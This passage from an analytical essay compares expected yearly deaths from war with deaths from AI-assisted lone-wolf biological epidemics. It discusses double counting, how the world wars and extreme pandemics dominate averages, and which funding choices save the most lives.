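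Suppose that in one year wars kill 30,000 people with biological weapons and 200,000 with other weapons, and that biological attacks outside war kill another 20,000. War then accounts for 230,000 deaths and biological attacks for 50,000. Adding these totals gives 280,000 deaths instead of the actual 250,000, because it counts the 30,000 people killed by biological weapons in war twice.

Ending war would save 230,000 lives, and preventing all biological attacks would save 50,000. Both figures are correct and can be ranked, but adding them would count 30,000 people twice. Either a peace agreement or an effective defence against disease could save those 30,000, so the overlap also affects which remedy deserves the credit.

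### A few disasters dominate the average

Critics also object that rare catastrophes account for most of the expected deaths from epidemics. If those catastrophes are less likely than modeled, the estimated average could be far too high.

The world wars dominate the war average in the same way. Anyone who excludes the largest pandemics as too speculative should therefore also consider the war average without the world wars, although the world wars, unlike those pandemics, actually happened.

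Righetti's sources allow a rough version of that test. In the hand calculation for the main AI scenario, expected deaths are between 14,000 and 62,000 a year. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 5,500 and 15,000. Without the world wars, the war average falls from 3.83 million to about 550,000.

When the largest events are excluded from both sides, war is about 37 to 100 times as deadly as lone-wolf epidemics, compared with about 60 to 270 times when they are included. War is deadlier either way, but excluding the largest events from only one side can reverse the order. Comparing the smallest wars with the largest imaginable pandemics makes biological threats look far worse, and comparing the world wars with ordinary outbreaks makes them look negligible.

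The objection is stronger against estimates that count only catastrophes. The tournament's figures of 82,000 and 310,000 expected deaths a year come entirely from events that would each kill at least 800 million people. If such events are impossible, both figures should be zero, and records of smaller attacks cannot show that they are possible. However, accepting the experts' 3% estimate means accepting that expected deaths from these events exceed the deaths caused by current wars.

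### Where effort would save the most lives

Even a reliable ranking would not show where to spend money. The number of lives a programme saves depends on both the size of the problem and the share of it that the programme can prevent:

**Lives saved per year = (deaths per year) × (share prevented)**

Suppose $100 million would prevent 5% of the 14,000 deaths in Righetti's main AI scenario, saving 700 lives a year. The same money spent on peacekeeping would have to prevent 0.29% of the 2025 war deaths to save as many. Both percentages are hypothetical, but the example shows that spending on the smaller danger can save more lives. A death toll may also be low because of earlier spending, in which case cutting that spending would be a mistake.

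Preventing every lone-wolf epidemic at Righetti's baseline would save 2,000 lives a year by his published median, less than 1% of the number killed in war in 2025. Righetti writes that the baseline risk is well below other public health priorities. He thinks that even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year, as in his AI scenarios, have to compete for attention with natural pandemics and global health. He therefore recommends targeted safeguards that preserve AI's benefits for medicine, and compares them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

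The comparison is more useful to a government or donor that could fund either peacekeeping or biosecurity than to an AI company. An AI company can put safeguards on its models but has little power to end the war in Ukraine, so the size of the death toll from war gives it no reason to neglect those safeguards.

For such a funder, counting only deaths from attacks understates the value of some biological defences. Vaccines and early detection also work against natural epidemics. A programme that lowered Madhav and colleagues' average of 2.5 million deaths a year by 1% would save 25,000 lives annually, more than the 14,000 deaths in Righetti's main AI scenario. Preventing wars also averts deaths that UCDP doesn't count, because it prevents famine and keeps hospitals and disease surveillance working.
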